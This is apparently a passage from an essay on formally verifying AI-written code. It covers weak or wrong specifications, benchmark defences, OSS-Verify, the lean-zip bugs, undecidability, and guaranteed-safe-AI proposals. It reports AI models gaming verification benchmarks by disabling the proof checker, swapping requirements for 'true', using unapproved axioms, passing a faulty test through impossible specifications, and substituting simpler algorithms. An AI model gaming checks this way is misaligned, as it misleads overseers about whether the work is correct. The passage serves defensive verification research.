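GPT-5.5 proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues count only complete projects, because any unproved specification could leave a bug undetected. An unproved specification matters even more when the producer is hostile. For example, a sync program that satisfies the local′ and server′ lines of Ana's specification but not the sent line could upload her key.

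### Wrong and weak specifications

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects invalid ones. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. His argument is sound for errors in the proof, but a checker cannot detect when a specification fails to express what the user wanted. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls this the "intent-specification gap".

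The CLEVER results show how easily such an error can go unnoticed. The three AI systems that Sosso and colleagues tested each proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the faulty specifications. They did so more often when the error made the specification weaker.

One common mistake was to write "and" instead of "if". For instance, a specification can reasonably require that "for every i, if i is a position in the list, item i is positive". Changing this to "for every i, i is a position in the list and item i is positive" makes it impossible to satisfy, because some numbers lie beyond the end of any list. An impossible requirement doesn't harm a consumer, since no program can obtain a certificate for it, but it can distort a benchmark. CLEVER's test treated any two impossible specifications as equivalent, and Claude passed it this way on two faulty problems.

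Benchmark developers have several defences against weak specifications and cheating:

- Bursuc and colleagues rejected solutions that switched off the proof checker or replaced a requirement with "true". They also inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. They kept these as valid tasks, though not the ones they had intended.
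- Ye and colleagues let models change only marked parts of a project and rejected any unapproved axioms. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove, 14 per cent failed because the grader classed the attempt as cheating.
- Ye and colleagues also let a model submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that several specifications contradicted one another. This exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, but it can't show that a specification is complete or means what its author intended.

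A specification can also be correct but leave out something the consumer wants. In five of the Vero runs, models replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one. The new programs were less efficient but still met every specification.

### Specifications made from existing tests

Specifications take work to write, so some projects derive them from existing material. *SWE-Proof* (2026) supplies specifications and proofs for 500 real programming tasks, starting from solutions known to be correct. This approach doesn't help a consumer who wants a program that nobody has written yet.

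OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, instead starts from fuzz harnesses, short test programs that feed generated inputs to a library. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the project compiles a library and its harness into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. It then generates the theorem that the program does not crash on any input smaller than 64 MB. Claude writes the proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the new version correct.

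OSS-Verify has covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, mentions one in an image decoder that a fuzzer is unlikely to find because it appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

But a harness usually makes one fixed series of calls, and the proof covers only that series. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, which is safe. If another program tries to read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read should return only the remaining 24. But the library mistakenly compares the second request with the size of the whole stream. Because 40 is less than 64, it copies all 40 bytes, including 16 from beyond the end.

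Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any legal series of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. These harnesses are harder to verify because the proof has to cover series of any length. Even such a proof would not rule out the harmful sync program, which uploads Ana's key without crashing or misusing any library.

Writing down the intended rule can help find bugs even without a formal proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by reasoning informally about whether code was correct. It found 8 when it had only the code and all 21 when it also had the rule that the code broke. The model may have memorized some of the older bugs, but it had the same advantage in both trials.

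### lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that de Moura described. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but it does not require the compressed output to be smaller than the input. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format.

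*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude test what was left. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with over 105 million runs in total. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

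One was a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of the compressed data it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded data size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. This part of the program had no specification, and the agents had proved nothing about it, so no proof was wrong.

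The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then allocates about 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a five-line program could trigger it. A hostile producer who knew of it could have caused the overflow on purpose in a program whose proofs assumed the runtime was correct.

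### Why undecidability does not rule out certificates

Two mathematical results seem to rule out a reliable check for harmful programs. The first, Rice's theorem, implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it meets Ana's specification or any other condition on behaviour that some programs meet and others don't.

In the 1980s Fred Cohen made a similar argument about computer viruses. Suppose a detector correctly labels every program as a virus or as harmless. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then does nothing if the label is "virus" and spreads if the label is "harmless", so either label would be wrong.

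Certificates avoid this problem because the checker only has to decide whether a particular proof is valid. The producer has to find the proof, and the consumer rejects any program without one.

Cohen's trick does not defeat a sound checker. A program could try every possible certificate for itself, one by one, and upload Ana's key if the checker would accept any of them as proof that the program never uploads it. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and upload the key, which would make the certificate false. A sound checker never accepts a false certificate, so the program searches forever and never uploads the key. It is safe in that respect, but it can't be certified, so the consumer rejects it.

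Undecidability therefore leads the consumer to reject some safe programs, but not to accept harmful ones. A producer can often avoid such a rejection by rewriting the program in a form that is easier to verify, as the models did in Vero.

### Can a specification define harm?

A producer can't certify that a program is harmless in general without a formal definition of harm, and there is no agreed definition. Ana may want a program to copy her private key to her new laptop, but the same program would harm her if the laptop belonged to a thief. An employer may want a complete backup of an employee's computer, while the employee may consider it surveillance. More computing power or better proofs would not settle either case, because the answer depends on who owns the machine, what they agreed to and whose interests count.

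Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of advanced AI on proof. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their plan extends proof-carrying code and uses a powerful AI system to find the proofs. In 2024 David Dalrymple and others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model.

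Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, while the most serious threats from AI would happen in the physical world. He argued that people can't model that world precisely enough, or measure its current state in enough detail, for a proof to guarantee what will happen. In his view, a proof could at best cover a rough approximation of the world over a short time.

Experience with ordinary software gives this objection some support. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) notes that the developers of one tool for verifying device drivers spent decades building and maintaining accurate models of the operating system. An operating system is far simpler than a city or a human body, and its developers can read its source code.

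Defenders of the framework can reply that engineers already rely on approximate models and allow for error with safety margins. A model can include uncertainty, so that the proof puts an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. This reply works well for bridges but less well for software, because the author of a harmful program can deliberately search for mistakes in the model.

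The same difficulty affects a less strict proposal in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, which conjectures that a verifier could be extremely useful if it were right in, say, 99.99 per cent of cases. That accuracy might be excellent for code from honest producers, but a hostile producer could keep submitting different harmful programs until the verifier accepted one.

Dickson's objection is weaker when everything the specification mentions is inside a computer. Ana's specification needs a model of her files, her account and the messages between them, and the host controls most of these. Because the specification forbids sending her key to anyone, it doesn't need a model of what a thief would do with the key.

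Even a perfect model of the world would not provide a definition of harm. Defenders can reasonably reply that a specification could rule out only a few severe harms. Someone would still have to list those harms, and the certificate would show only that a program avoids the harms on the list, not that the program is harmless.

### Narrow specifications for narrow components

Complete specifications are most practical for small components whose job people already agree on. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a library for part of SHRINCS, a digital signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin. Under human guidance, language models wrote most of the proofs that the C code matches a formal description of the scheme and that the scheme is secure under stated assumptions. Reviewers can skip the proofs and concentrate on whether the definitions and assumptions are right. The library's developer wrote a tutorial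 to help them do this.

Definitions can still be a lot to read. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 project in which Claude Code translated part of a research paper into Lean. Definitions made up more than 60 per cent of the result. The person supervising Claude Code trusted the proofs but thought a careful audit of the definitions would be very hard work.

Even a narrow component can have several descriptions that need to match. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team proved the protocol sound in Lean but made no guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Someone has to compare them by hand.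 A valid proof also shows only which model generated a reply, so a harmful program written by that model would still pass.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment, provided there are concrete plans for adopting the verified versions. For untrusted code, the components that control access to files and the network are a sensible place to start.

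Ana's backup software could work this way. A small verified component would meet her three-line specification, and only that component could read her files or contact the server. The rest of the software, such as menus, settings and a search function, could be much larger and have no proof. It could trigger a backup but could not choose the files or the account. It could still display "Backup complete" without starting one, so the component would need its own way to show Ana when it last ran.
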